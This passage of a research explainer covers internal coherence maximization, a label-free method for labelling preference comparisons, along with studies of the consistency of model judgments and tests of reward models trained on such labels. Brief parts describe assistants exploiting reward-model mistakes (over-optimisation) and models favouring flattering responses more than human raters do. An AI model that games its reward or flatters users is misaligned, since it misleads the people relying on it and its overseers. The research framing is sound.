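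This is far better than the 53% that CCS achieved on Alpaca. However, Maiya and colleagues used only models that had already been through assistant training, usually including some training on human preferences. So although the probes needed no labels, the models had probably been trained on many. Their method also has no explicit consistency term. It assumes that the wanted judgment is the most salient difference between the two halves of each contrast pair. Adding labels helped more on text quality than on common-sense reasoning, which they attribute to text quality being more subjective. We would expect this if the structure of the data does less to determine judgments of taste.

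### Should preference judgments be consistent?

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever has happened before. It also reports Donald Davidson's view that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefer", as it is of "longer than".

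Reward models provide a more practical argument for ruling out preference cycles. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can't represent a cycle. If the labels contain cycles, training has to resolve them, and the result may depend on details that nobody chose deliberately.

Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that more information would fill in one way, gaps that could be filled in several ways, and gaps that can't be filled at all. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Requiring ties to be transitive is also hard to defend. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so in a long series where each cup has one more grain than the last, each may seem as good as the next. If "equally good"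 were transitive, a cup with 999 grains would then be as good as one with none.

Requiring opposite answers for every pair can produce labels for preferences that nobody has. Suppose two responses to the meal-delivery plan both identify the flaw, one a little more gently. The founder may not care which one they get, or may be unable to weigh kindness against directness. A forced label for this pair looks the same as the label for a pair in which one response misses the flaw.

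Inconsistency on near-ties may not matter much. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, then checked the resulting rankings against human ones. On the readability task, the small model Gemma-3-4B kept the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the texts was reversed, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69.

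Across the twelve combinations of model and task, a judge's consistency on pairs that humans rated far apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. On pairs that humans rated close together, the correlation was only 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few data points. Brocai and Becker explain that a flipped verdict on a near-tie is expected noise, while one on a clear case is a real error. A rule that treats all contradictions alike ignores this difference.

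But near-ties can't explain everything. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If each item had one score plus independent noise, the probabilities would satisfy a simple condition. Whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C,

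P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

All seven models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

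Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model may be mixing several transitive rankings. The rater who counted wins on accuracy, warmth and brevity shows how a mixture can produce a cycle. A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into three groups, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The explanation isn't certain, because related errors across comparisons could look similar and nobody has checked the inferred rankings independently. On the factual tasks, the "several rankings" seem to reflect confusion about particular items, such as the size of Denver.

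If value-laden cases allow several coherent standards, a search for one consistent set of labels has to choose among them or blend them, and consistency doesn't determine which standard to keep.

### Do models' preference judgments fit a single utility?

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models nine short descriptions of what a person wanted, such as a traveller whose main priority was a low fare, and asked them to estimate, in dollars, how much that person would value particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In July 2026 they asked each model 300 questions 15 times each, collecting 27,000 answers.

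Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If all the answers reflect one utility, or scale of value, then answers to the two kinds of question must agree. For example, if a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y, and the fares are $300 and $350, then X is worth $100 more than its fare and Y $150 more. The model should therefore answer that Y's fare would have to rise by $50 to make the traveller indifferent.

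The team also compared direct answers with sums of smaller steps. The change in value from X to Z should equal the change from X to Y plus the change from Y to Z. They let each item have any value, so a failure can't result from a wrong guess about how people value legroom or floor space.

No model passed, as five of the six failed for all nine descriptions and Qwen failed for four. Even the best-fitting set of values left an average error of 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. The table shows the share of comparisons in which two ways of estimating the same difference disagreed by more than sampling error, and the share in which separate valuations and direct comparison clearly favoured opposite offers.

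| Model | Direct answer disagrees with sum of steps | Direct answer disagrees with separate valuations | Separate valuations favour the opposite offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

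The last column is the most relevant to labels that only record which option is better, and its figures are fairly low. A model can rank offers sensibly even if its estimates of the dollar differences between them are incoherent. Qwen's low rates of disagreement are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. It had the largest average errors on flights and hotels, so its answers probably varied so much between calls that the test had trouble detecting contradictions.

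Still, changing the form of the question reversed up to one comparison in eight. A label-free method that uses only one form of question would not detect this. It could produce a perfectly consistent set of labels, and a different form of question might produce a different set that is also perfectly consistent.

People aren't fully consistent either. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes report intransitive preferences, although serious violations are rare once researchers allow for random error. The amount people say they would pay for something also depends on how the question is framed. The audit included no human answers, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than people.

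A perfect score also would not have shown that a model understood the traveller. Ford and colleagues stress that a model's answers could fit a single utility function that the person would reject. For example, a model could value every hour saved at exactly $200 and pass every test, even though a traveller who mainly wants a low fare would never pay that much. To detect this, they propose asking the people who wrote the descriptions the same questions.

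## How does internal coherence maximization label comparisons?

ICM searches for a labelling that follows the consistency rules and lets a base model predict each label well from the others. With ten pairs of responses, the rules allow 1,024 ways to pick the winners. In most of these, the winners have nothing in common, so knowing nine of them doesn't help the model predict the tenth. In a few, the winner is always the more helpful response, or always the longer one, so a model that has seen nine examples can usually predict the tenth.

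### The prompt and the score

Wen and colleagues turn each comparison into a sentence for the base model to complete. The prompt contains the user's query, the two responses and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. It ends with the words "I think this Claim is". The label is True or False, and the model gives each of these words a probability of coming next. In one comparison from the Alpaca dataset, the user wants a sudoku puzzle. Response A claims to have attached one, while response B explains how sudoku works.

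To measure how predictable a label is, ICM puts all the other comparisons and their current labels in front of this prompt, as in-context examples. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other comparisons and their labels)

D is the whole labelled set, xᵢ is one comparison, yᵢ is its label, and P(D) is the set's mutual predictability. A label that the model predicts with certainty contributes zero to P(D), and any other label contributes a negative amount, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A label with a probability of 90% contributes −0.11, one with 50% contributes −0.69, and one with 10% contributes −2.30.

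The other part of the score counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. (The paper describes c at one point as an indicator of consistency, but I(D) only works as a penalty if 1 marks a contradiction.) Because i and j each run over the whole set, every contradictory pair counts twice. The overall score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

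where α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues normally use 50.

### Scoring four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements about lying and honesty, and about hacking tests and writing correct code. (Hacking tests means getting a program to pass its tests without doing its job.) The version here phrases them as comparisons:

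1. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
2. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
3. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking tests.
4. Hacking tests is more harmless than writing correct code.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and α is 50. Each probability is what a model might give to every label in that row after seeing the other three.

| Labelling | Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
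|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Reversed | False, True, False, True | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −32.5 |
| Mixed | True, False, False, True | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All True | True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The mixed labelling ranks honesty above lying, but ranks hacking tests above writing correct code. It contains no contradictions, so a consistency rule alone would accept it. It scores badly because no familiar idea connects the labels, so a model that has seen three of them will tend to guess the fourth wrong.

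The reversed labelling scores much better. After seeing "True" next to the worse option a few times, a model can infer the pattern and continue it. The labels are therefore coherent, but they track the concept "more harmful". Only the word "harmless" in the prompt lowers the score, by making each reversed label slightly less probable. If a meaningless word replaced "harmless", the intended and reversed labellings would have about the same score.

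CCS has no such tie-breaker, because its loss stays the same when every verdict flips. ICM can determine which way the labels should go without a person checking, as long as the model uses the word roughly as the researcher does. But the word may have fairly little influence once the prompt contains a hundred examples labeled the opposite way, so most of the tie-breaking probably has to happen early in the search, when there are few labels.

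The all-True labelling has the highest score in the table despite its two contradictory pairs. With these probabilities, the intended labelling would score higher only if α were below about 18.

### The task description as human input

ICM doesn't need anyone to label examples, but somebody has to write the claim that the model judges. According to Wen and colleagues, this is because the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. They suggest that ICM could label which of two responses more closely follows each principle in a constitution (a written set of principles for an assistant). Those labels would then be used to train a reward model.

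Adding a persona to the prompt changes the target from the model's general understanding of "helpful" to its impression of what a certain group prefers. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to label examples for particular personas, such as people in one country or supporters of one party. In one task, the model chooses between two responses on behalf of a type of user. One type wants direct, concise replies with the facts first, and another wants an empathetic coach. In the meal-delivery example, labels for the fact-first user should favour the blunt response A, while labels for the user who wants a coach might favour the flattering response B. The two sets of labels could each be perfectly coherent even where they differ.

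Mahbub and colleagues also describe a way to add a few human labels. They find the questions whose labels the model predicts least confidently from the other labels, have a person answer them, and rerun the search with the human answers fixed.

The labels may not follow the description. Canavan and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested picked up the most salient feature of the data, even when the prompt named a different one. But the choice of words probably matters a lot. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' forum post, someone who had been replicating the project thought that consistency and the words naming each concept, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", were the larger factors.

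Even the formatting of a prompt can affect accuracy. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the original experiments ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so a prompt that already ends with one is unusual input, and the models mostly predict that a number comes next. For example, when given "The capital of France is" followed by an extra space, the model gave the distance from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little, and improved accuracy with randomly labelled examples by more.

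### The search

The number of possible labellings doubles with each extra comparison, so ICM can't score them all. It uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, a technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so as not to get stuck, and fewer later:

1. Choose eight examples at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may or may not already have a label.
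3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions that the new label creates.
5. Compare the score with what it was before. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and on the current "temperature".
6. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

Although the starting labels are random, they show the model what kind of task it is doing. Wen and colleagues found that with no starting labels, the model performed close to chance. Labelling the whole dataset at the start, either randomly or with the model's zero-shot predictions, also worked badly because the search often couldn't recover from so many errors. Starting with eight labels worked well.

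Wen and colleagues also tested the search with all eight starting labels wrong. On TruthfulQA, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell moderately, but the final labels weren't all reversed. They explain that the search can return to early labels and correct them. The result suggests that the wording of a task can overcome a few misleading examples, at least on questions of fact. They don't report the same test for preferences, where the model's initial opinions may be weaker.

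In step 2, the search favours unlabelled examples that are logically connected to labelled ones. If "A is more helpful than B" already has a label, the search might be 100 times as likely to pick the same pair in the opposite order as to pick an unrelated example. This gives the consistency rule related labels to check. It also makes some labels easy to predict, because the model can simply invert the verdict on the same two responses elsewhere in the prompt.

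The temperature T at step n follows the formula

T = max(T_min, T₀ / (1 + β log n))

and the search keeps a change that lowers the score with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U(D). These are the settings in the paper:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Random starting labels (K) | 8 |
| Weight on mutual predictability (α) | 50, sometimes reduced to 20 or 30 |
| Starting temperature (T₀) | 10 |
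| Minimum temperature (T_min) | 0.01 |
| Cooling rate (β) | 0.99 |

With these values and a natural logarithm, the search becomes more selective quite quickly at first and then slowly:

| Step | Temperature | Chance of keeping a 1-point fall | Chance of keeping a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 90% | 61% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 72% | 19% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 57% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 46% | 2% |

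The minimum temperature has no practical effect, since the temperature is still about 1 after 10,000 steps.

A larger α makes the score fall more for the same loss of predictability. Wen and colleagues report that a large α usually produces better labels but can make the search reject too many of them. When the search is slow, they reduce α to 20 or 30. They base this adjustment only on the search's speed on the training data, so it needs no correct answers. Mahbub and colleagues kept α at 50 and used the same temperatures for six models and four datasets, but they warn that very different tasks might need new settings.

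In the published formula, each new label adds a negative term to P(D), since no log-probability can be above zero. When α is 50, the term for a label with a probability of 90% subtracts 5.3 points. Adding that label raises the score only if it makes the other labels easier to predict and so raises their terms by more than 5.3 points in total. By step 100, the search would reject most labels that don't help in this way, even clearly correct ones.

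The software may avoid this problem by calculating the score differently. Mahbub and colleagues report coherence scores of about 100 to 150, but the published formula cannot produce a positive score. The software may instead average, across all labels, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen label and the alternative. Dividing the reported scores by 50 would then give average gaps of 2 to 3 nats, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 88–95%. This is a guess, but if it is right, adding a predictable label needn't lower the score.

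### Repairing contradictions

When α is 50, adding 1 to I(D) costs as much as losing 1/50 = 0.02 nats of predictability. A contradictory pair counts twice, so it costs 0.04 nats. The model could make up for that by raising the probability of a single label from 50% to 52%. This is why the all-True labelling came out on top in the four-statement example. (If the software does average over labels, a contradictory pair would weigh more, because it would have to be offset by a gain of 0.04 nats on every label.)

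Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they added the repair step, which enforces most of the consistency. This step picks a contradictory pair of labels, tries every consistent way to label the two examples, and chooses the one with the highest score. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times.

Suppose the search has labelled all four statements about harmlessness True, and the repair step starts with the comparison between honesty and lying. The labels on the other two statements cancel out, so the choice depends mainly on what the model understands by "harmless". If honesty wins, the repair step moves on to the comparison about code, where it chooses the intended labelling because it scores −21.1, higher than the mixed labelling's −183.3. If lying won the first comparison instead, hacking tests would win the second for the same reason,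 and all four labels would be the reverse of the intended ones.

It also matters that the search repairs contradictions before scoring a new label. A correct label may contradict several wrong ones that agree with one another, and the search would probably reject it if scoring came first. Repairing first gives the search a chance to change the old labels before it scores them all together.

Asymmetry alone would still allow every label to be False. The rule does prevent collapse in practice, so the software presumably requires one True label and one False label for each pair of responses.

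### What happens without the consistency rule

Wen and colleagues tested ICM without logical consistency. On Alpaca, the search then almost always gave every example the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, so the results there were only moderately worse.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that the base model starts with weaker preferences on the Alpaca comparisons. Its zero-shot accuracy there was about 50%, compared with 60% on TruthfulQA. If the content of a comparison barely affects the model's prediction, the labels already in the prompt will have more influence. A few extra True labels make the next one more likely to be True, and the effect grows with each label added. Many models also favour whichever response comes first, which pushes both orders of a pair towards the same label.

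*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar problem on a different task, finding the first mistake in a step-by-step solution. The score usually favoured answers close to the truth, but it also rewarded two useless patterns: placing the mistake in the first step of every solution, and finding no mistakes at all. The researchers attribute this to quirks of in-context learning. They add a penalty that applies only when more than about 75% of the answers in a batch fall into these patterns.

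The TruthfulQA result needs some caution because its consistency rule leaked information about the correct answers. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their *gold* labels matched. The Alpaca rule doesn't have this problem, since anyone can swap the order of two responses without knowing which is better.

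Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the most important part of the score. They say that removing the consistency rule often leaves the best runs about as good but makes results vary more, because more runs collapse. They also suggest that mutual predictability enforces subtler kinds of consistency that would be hard to write as rules. Fabien Roger, a co-author, became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential after researchers he was mentoring ran follow-up experiments. For preferences, the ablation at least shows that predictability isn't enough, because the most predictable set of labels on Alpaca is usually one that expresses no preference between the responses.

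### How the cost grows

ICM takes a lot of computation because each new label changes the prompt for all the others, so the search has to recalculate the probability of every existing label to find out whether the score has risen. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that a set of n labels needs at least about n/2 forward passes (single runs of the model) per label, or n²/2 in total. That comes to about 8,000 passes for 128 comparisons, 33,000 for 256, and 2.1 million for labelling all 2,048 Alpaca training comparisons in a single search. The prompts also get longer as the set grows, so each pass tends to take more computation.

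These totals assume that the search considers each example once. Wen and colleagues report an average of 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K, for sets of 128. In one version of their paper, they call these figures forward passes, which greatly understates the computation the method needs. The repair step adds passes because it scores each alternative.

Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four powerful H200 data-centre chips. Mahbub and colleagues report that a single search took four to six hours. Bootstrapping, a simpler method that uses the model's predictions from one round as the in-context examples for the next, labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues describe its labels as similar in accuracy to ICM's.

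The length of the examples also limits the method, because all the labelled comparisons have to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Wen and colleagues could fit about 160 Alpaca comparisons into a prompt, but a single comparison from the data used to train a commercial assistant can be thousands of tokens long.

### A version for larger datasets

For their experiments with Claude models, Wen and colleagues therefore designed a scalable variant, which fine-tunes the model on the other labels instead of putting them in the prompt. Measuring mutual predictability exactly would then require a separate fine-tuned model for each label, trained on all the rest. The variant saves work by leaving out a group of labels at a time:

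1. Label the whole dataset with the base model's own predictions, and repair any contradictions.
2. Divide the examples at random into groups called folds, keeping logically related examples together.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds. Use that copy to relabel the fold, then repair any contradictions.
4. Combine the new labels and fine-tune the model on them.
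5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

For example, with 5,000 examples and ten folds, each round would need ten models trained on 4,500 labels each, and one more trained on the full set. The ten models can train at the same time, whereas the original search has to add labels one by one. Keeping related examples in the same fold stops a model from learning the label for "B is better than A" and inverting it to label "A is better than B".

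The repair step is also simpler. For each set of related examples, it keeps the label in which the model is most confident and changes the others to be consistent with it. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to the claim that A is better when A comes first, and 90% to the claim that B is better when B comes first. Both claims would be labeled True. The repair step keeps the True label for the claim that B is better and changes the other label to False.

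This can cancel out a bias towards the first response. Let d be how strongly the model leans towards A, and b how strongly it leans towards whichever response comes first, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of True divided by the probability of False). Then:

log-odds that A is better, with A first = b + d

log-odds that B is better, with B first = b − d

If b is large, both claims come out True. But b + d is greater than b − d whenever d is positive, so the more confident verdict matches the model's actual leaning, however large b is. The same reasoning works in reverse if the bias is towards the second response and both claims come out False. This reasoning assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders. It may partly explain why Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with contradictions removed worked almost as well on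 Alpaca as fine-tuning on gold labels.

For the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, Wen and colleagues used the variant to label 5,000 comparisons by whether one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The variant starts by labelling everything at once, which often trapped the original search, but it then replaces all the labels in every round. It doesn't calculate U(D) or use α or a temperature, and it keeps the new labels whether or not they are more coherent. The version that labelled data for a chat assistant therefore works more like repeated bootstrapping with a consistency rule than like a search for the highest-scoring set, although both versions are called internal coherence maximization.

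## How good are reward models trained on these labels?

In the first experiments, reward models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. Later work got similar results with much simpler methods, so the experiments are stronger evidence that base models already contain a lot of information about what raters prefer than that the search is useful.

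### The Alpaca result

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B as a reward model, to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. They used 2,048 Alpaca comparisons for training and 933 for testing. They trained one version on ICM's labels, one on human labels, and one on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial assistant model from OpenAI. To get the GPT-4o labels, they asked the model about each example ten times and took the most common answer.

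Alpaca's test labels were majority votes of four raters, but each of its human training labels came from a single rater. This affects comparisons with the other three tasks, where the training labels were as reliable as the test labels. The table shows the test accuracy of a Llama model trained on each set of labels.

| Task | Benchmark's own training labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
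| GSM8K (math solutions) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Gender of blog authors | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca (one rater per label) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

ICM scored about a point lower on the first three tasks and 2.5 points higher on Alpaca, a lead of about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Accuracy varied by less than a point between training runs, but a test set of this size adds more uncertainty. If the two models disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 points, so the lead may well be real but could also be due to chance.

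### Why one rater is easy to beat

Even if the lead is real, it doesn't show that ICM's labels reflect better judgment than the raters'. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected human comparisons of responses to Alpaca instructions and found that one person agreed with the majority of three others only about 66% of the time. Because single raters are noisy, a method can beat them just by being less noisy.

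A simple model shows how much steadiness is worth. Suppose that for each pair there is a typical verdict, and that each rater independently gives it with probability p. The majority of three raters then gives it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.74, this comes to 83%. One more rater will match that majority 0.74 × 0.83 + 0.26 × 0.17 = 66% of the time, which is the figure for real people. A judge with the same standard who never slipped would match it 83% of the time. Removing the slips therefore raises agreement with the majority by 17 points, with no improvement in taste or knowledge. These figures are the same for four raters if a coin flip decides ties.

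Real raters' mistakes are less uniform than this, since they are more common on close calls and some are shared between raters. Training also averages out some of the noise, because errors from causes such as tiredness can't be predicted from the text of a comparison, but having only 2,048 labels limits this averaging. ICM's labels should contain few isolated errors, because mutual predictability penalises labels that are hard to predict from the others.

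Pooling judgments has a similar effect when people and models classify texts, even though no individual judge improves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with three human coders per text, using Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Taking the humans' majority vote raised their agreement with individual models by 0.08 on average, and taking the models' majority vote raised their agreement with individual humans by 0.07.

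Noise reduction doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o as easily, because its labels were already majority votes over ten answers, yet they were no more useful than a single rater's. Wen and colleagues suggest that human training data limits how well commercial models judge helpfulness. GPT-4o might also consistently apply a different standard from the raters', for example by giving more weight to length or tone.

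In any case, this test couldn't have detected judgment better than the majority's. If three of four raters chose the flattering response to the meal-delivery plan, a reward model that chose the accurate one would be marked wrong. Showing that the labels are better than the raters' would require a different answer key, such as the judgments of people who had worked out the delivery costs.

### Equally accurate labels with random errors

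Wen and colleagues also tested whether a model might learn equally well from any labels that are mostly right. They made sets of labels with random errors, exactly as accurate as ICM's, and used each set as in-context examples for Llama models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better test accuracy, which they attribute to a closer fit with the model's own understanding of the task. Mahbub and colleagues later used a similar accuracy-matched control in their study of personas.

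The control shows that ICM's labeling errors differ in kind from random ones. A random error may mark an obviously useless response as better, which conflicts with the other examples. ICM's errors are more likely to be ones the model would have made anyway, so they conflict with very few of the other examples.

This makes ICM's errors easier to learn from, but they could be worse for training an assistant. Suppose 25% of the labels in each set are wrong, and ICM's errors all come from favouring the longer response. A reward model will learn to favour length, and reinforcement learning will then produce padded answers. Random errors weaken the reward signal but don't push the assistant in any particular direction.

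### Two assistants

Two versions of the assistant experiments appear under the title *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, so they are easy to confuse. Both used models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked.

| | June 2025 version | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Comparisons labelled by ICM | 6,000 | 5,000 |
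| Reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| Grader | Reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Production reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Result against the human-supervised assistant | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

In the June version, Wen and colleagues drew nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data that Anthropic used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled only 1.5% of them. The team trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the result. The team based the reward models on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model than the assistant, and calls this choice an oversight.

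The reward models were first tested on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is supposed to be better. The model trained without human labels chose the better response 75.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the model trained on Anthropic's human labels. One assistant was then trained against each reward model, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the head-to-head comparisons.

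The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% against the same human-supervised opponent. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 0.4 points and a 92% win rate is a lead of about 2.4. The advantage from dropping human labels was therefore small compared with the released model's lead. Wen and colleagues expected this, since the released model was trained for much longer on far more data, with a reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

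The revision reports a more modest result with a stronger model. The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels are particularly good in those last two areas, where careful people can check the answer. Training against the label-free reward model was also 2.5 times as fast on two sets of chat prompts.

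Only the wins on chat and safety concern preferences. They're the hardest to interpret because a high grade on a chat prompt reflects the grader's idea of a good reply, while a low grade on a math problem probably reflects a wrong answer.

### When human labels win

For the revision, the team also trained reward models on 512 or 5,000 comparisons, with either ICM's labels or production-quality human labels, and tested them all on RewardBench.

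| Base model | ICM, 512 comparisons | ICM, 5,000 comparisons | Compared with 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | ICM slightly ahead |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | Human labels ahead on average |

ICM improved with a stronger model and with more data. Wen and colleagues also report that 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM beat 512 human labels, by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This comparison is fair for someone who can afford only 512 human labels, but ICM had about ten times as many examples, so the result doesn't show that individual ICM labels are better than human ones.

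With 5,000 labels of each kind and the stronger model, human labels produced a better reward model than ICM labels did. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, Chat-Hard and Math-debiased, where most of the reward models were close to chance but Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels must have either taught the model something new or brought out something it already knew that ICM didn't.

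This result is somewhat surprising, since a stronger model might be expected to need human labels less. Wen and colleagues explain it by saying that a label-free method can't go beyond the abilities a model already has. They still predict that label-free methods will win once models are far better than people at the task. But a stronger model may also be better at learning from good labels, in which case human labels could stay ahead as long as people have something to add.

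### What can a production reward model show?

The grader in each assistant experiment was a production reward model, meaning one that Anthropic had built to train its released assistants. An assistant trained against a reward model may learn to exploit its mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its responses get worse. The assistant's own reward model can't detect this over-optimisation, but a separate grader can, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes.

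The grader probably didn't favour ICM either. It was a production reward model, which has presumably learned from human labels much like those behind the human-supervised assistant. If it favoured either assistant, it was that one, which makes ICM's 60% win rate more impressive.

There is also evidence that automated graders can rank training methods much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared eleven models in two settings, one where language models supplied both the training preferences and the final grades, and one where people supplied both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. But they collected human ratings to establish this agreement, whereas Wen and colleagues report only the reward model's grades for their assistants.

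Dubois and colleagues also found that two sources of preferences can seem equally accurate but affect training differently. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters about 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another. But experiments that used it in place of people gave qualitatively different results, especially on over-optimisation. To reproduce the results from human feedback, the team had to use 13 different simulated raters and flip 25% of the verdicts at random. A reward model's accuracy on a set of pairs, such as 75.0% on RewardBench, is therefore only a rough guide to the assistant trained with it.

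The revision contains a possible example. Most of the reward models, apparently including the one trained on ICM's labels, were near chance at choosing the better response in Chat-Hard comparisons. But Chat-Hard prompts were among those on which the label-free assistant improved fastest, according to the grader. One explanation is that a reward model can fail to identify the better of two tricky responses and still train a base model in ordinary good behaviour, such as answering the question. Another is that the label-free reward model and the grader both give higher scores to the same superficial features.

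The main weakness of this kind of test is that the graders may share the base models' preferences. Both came from one company and probably learned from much of the same text. If both favour confident, flattering or lengthy replies more than people do, an assistant with those habits will get high grades. This is a reasonable worry, because the commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering response much more often than human raters did.

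A production reward model may also be a poor judge for people whose tastes differ from those in its training data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared models' activations for responses that people had chosen and responses they had rejected. On standard preference datasets, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses were further apart after assistant training. On PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many cultural backgrounds, the averages were distinct in the base model, but the difference shrank or disappeared after assistant training. They conclude that aligned models are poor judges for such people. The distance between two averages is an indirect measure, and their models were small, but the result is a reason not to treat a high grade from a reward model as approval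 from people in general.

So a high grade from a production reward model is decent evidence that an assistant does what one company was already training its assistants to do. Of the four possible targets, the grade is closest to the verdict of a typical rater, as predicted by another model. It provides little evidence about what a particular population prefers, and less about what users, such as the founder of the meal-delivery business, would want after thinking it through.

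### Much simpler methods

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much each part of ICM contributed to its performance. They used the same datasets and similar settings, but left out the search for mutually predictable labels.

The simplest method was few-shot prompting, which puts a few labeled examples in the prompt, with the labels chosen at random. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example made the model significantly more accurate than no example, and brought its accuracy within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with gold labels.

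A random label is wrong half the time, so it can't have taught the model which responses people prefer. But like the random labels at the start of an ICM search, it does show the model the format. One complete example is a comparison followed by the word "True" or "False". The model's existing idea of "more helpful and harmless" can then affect which word it predicts.

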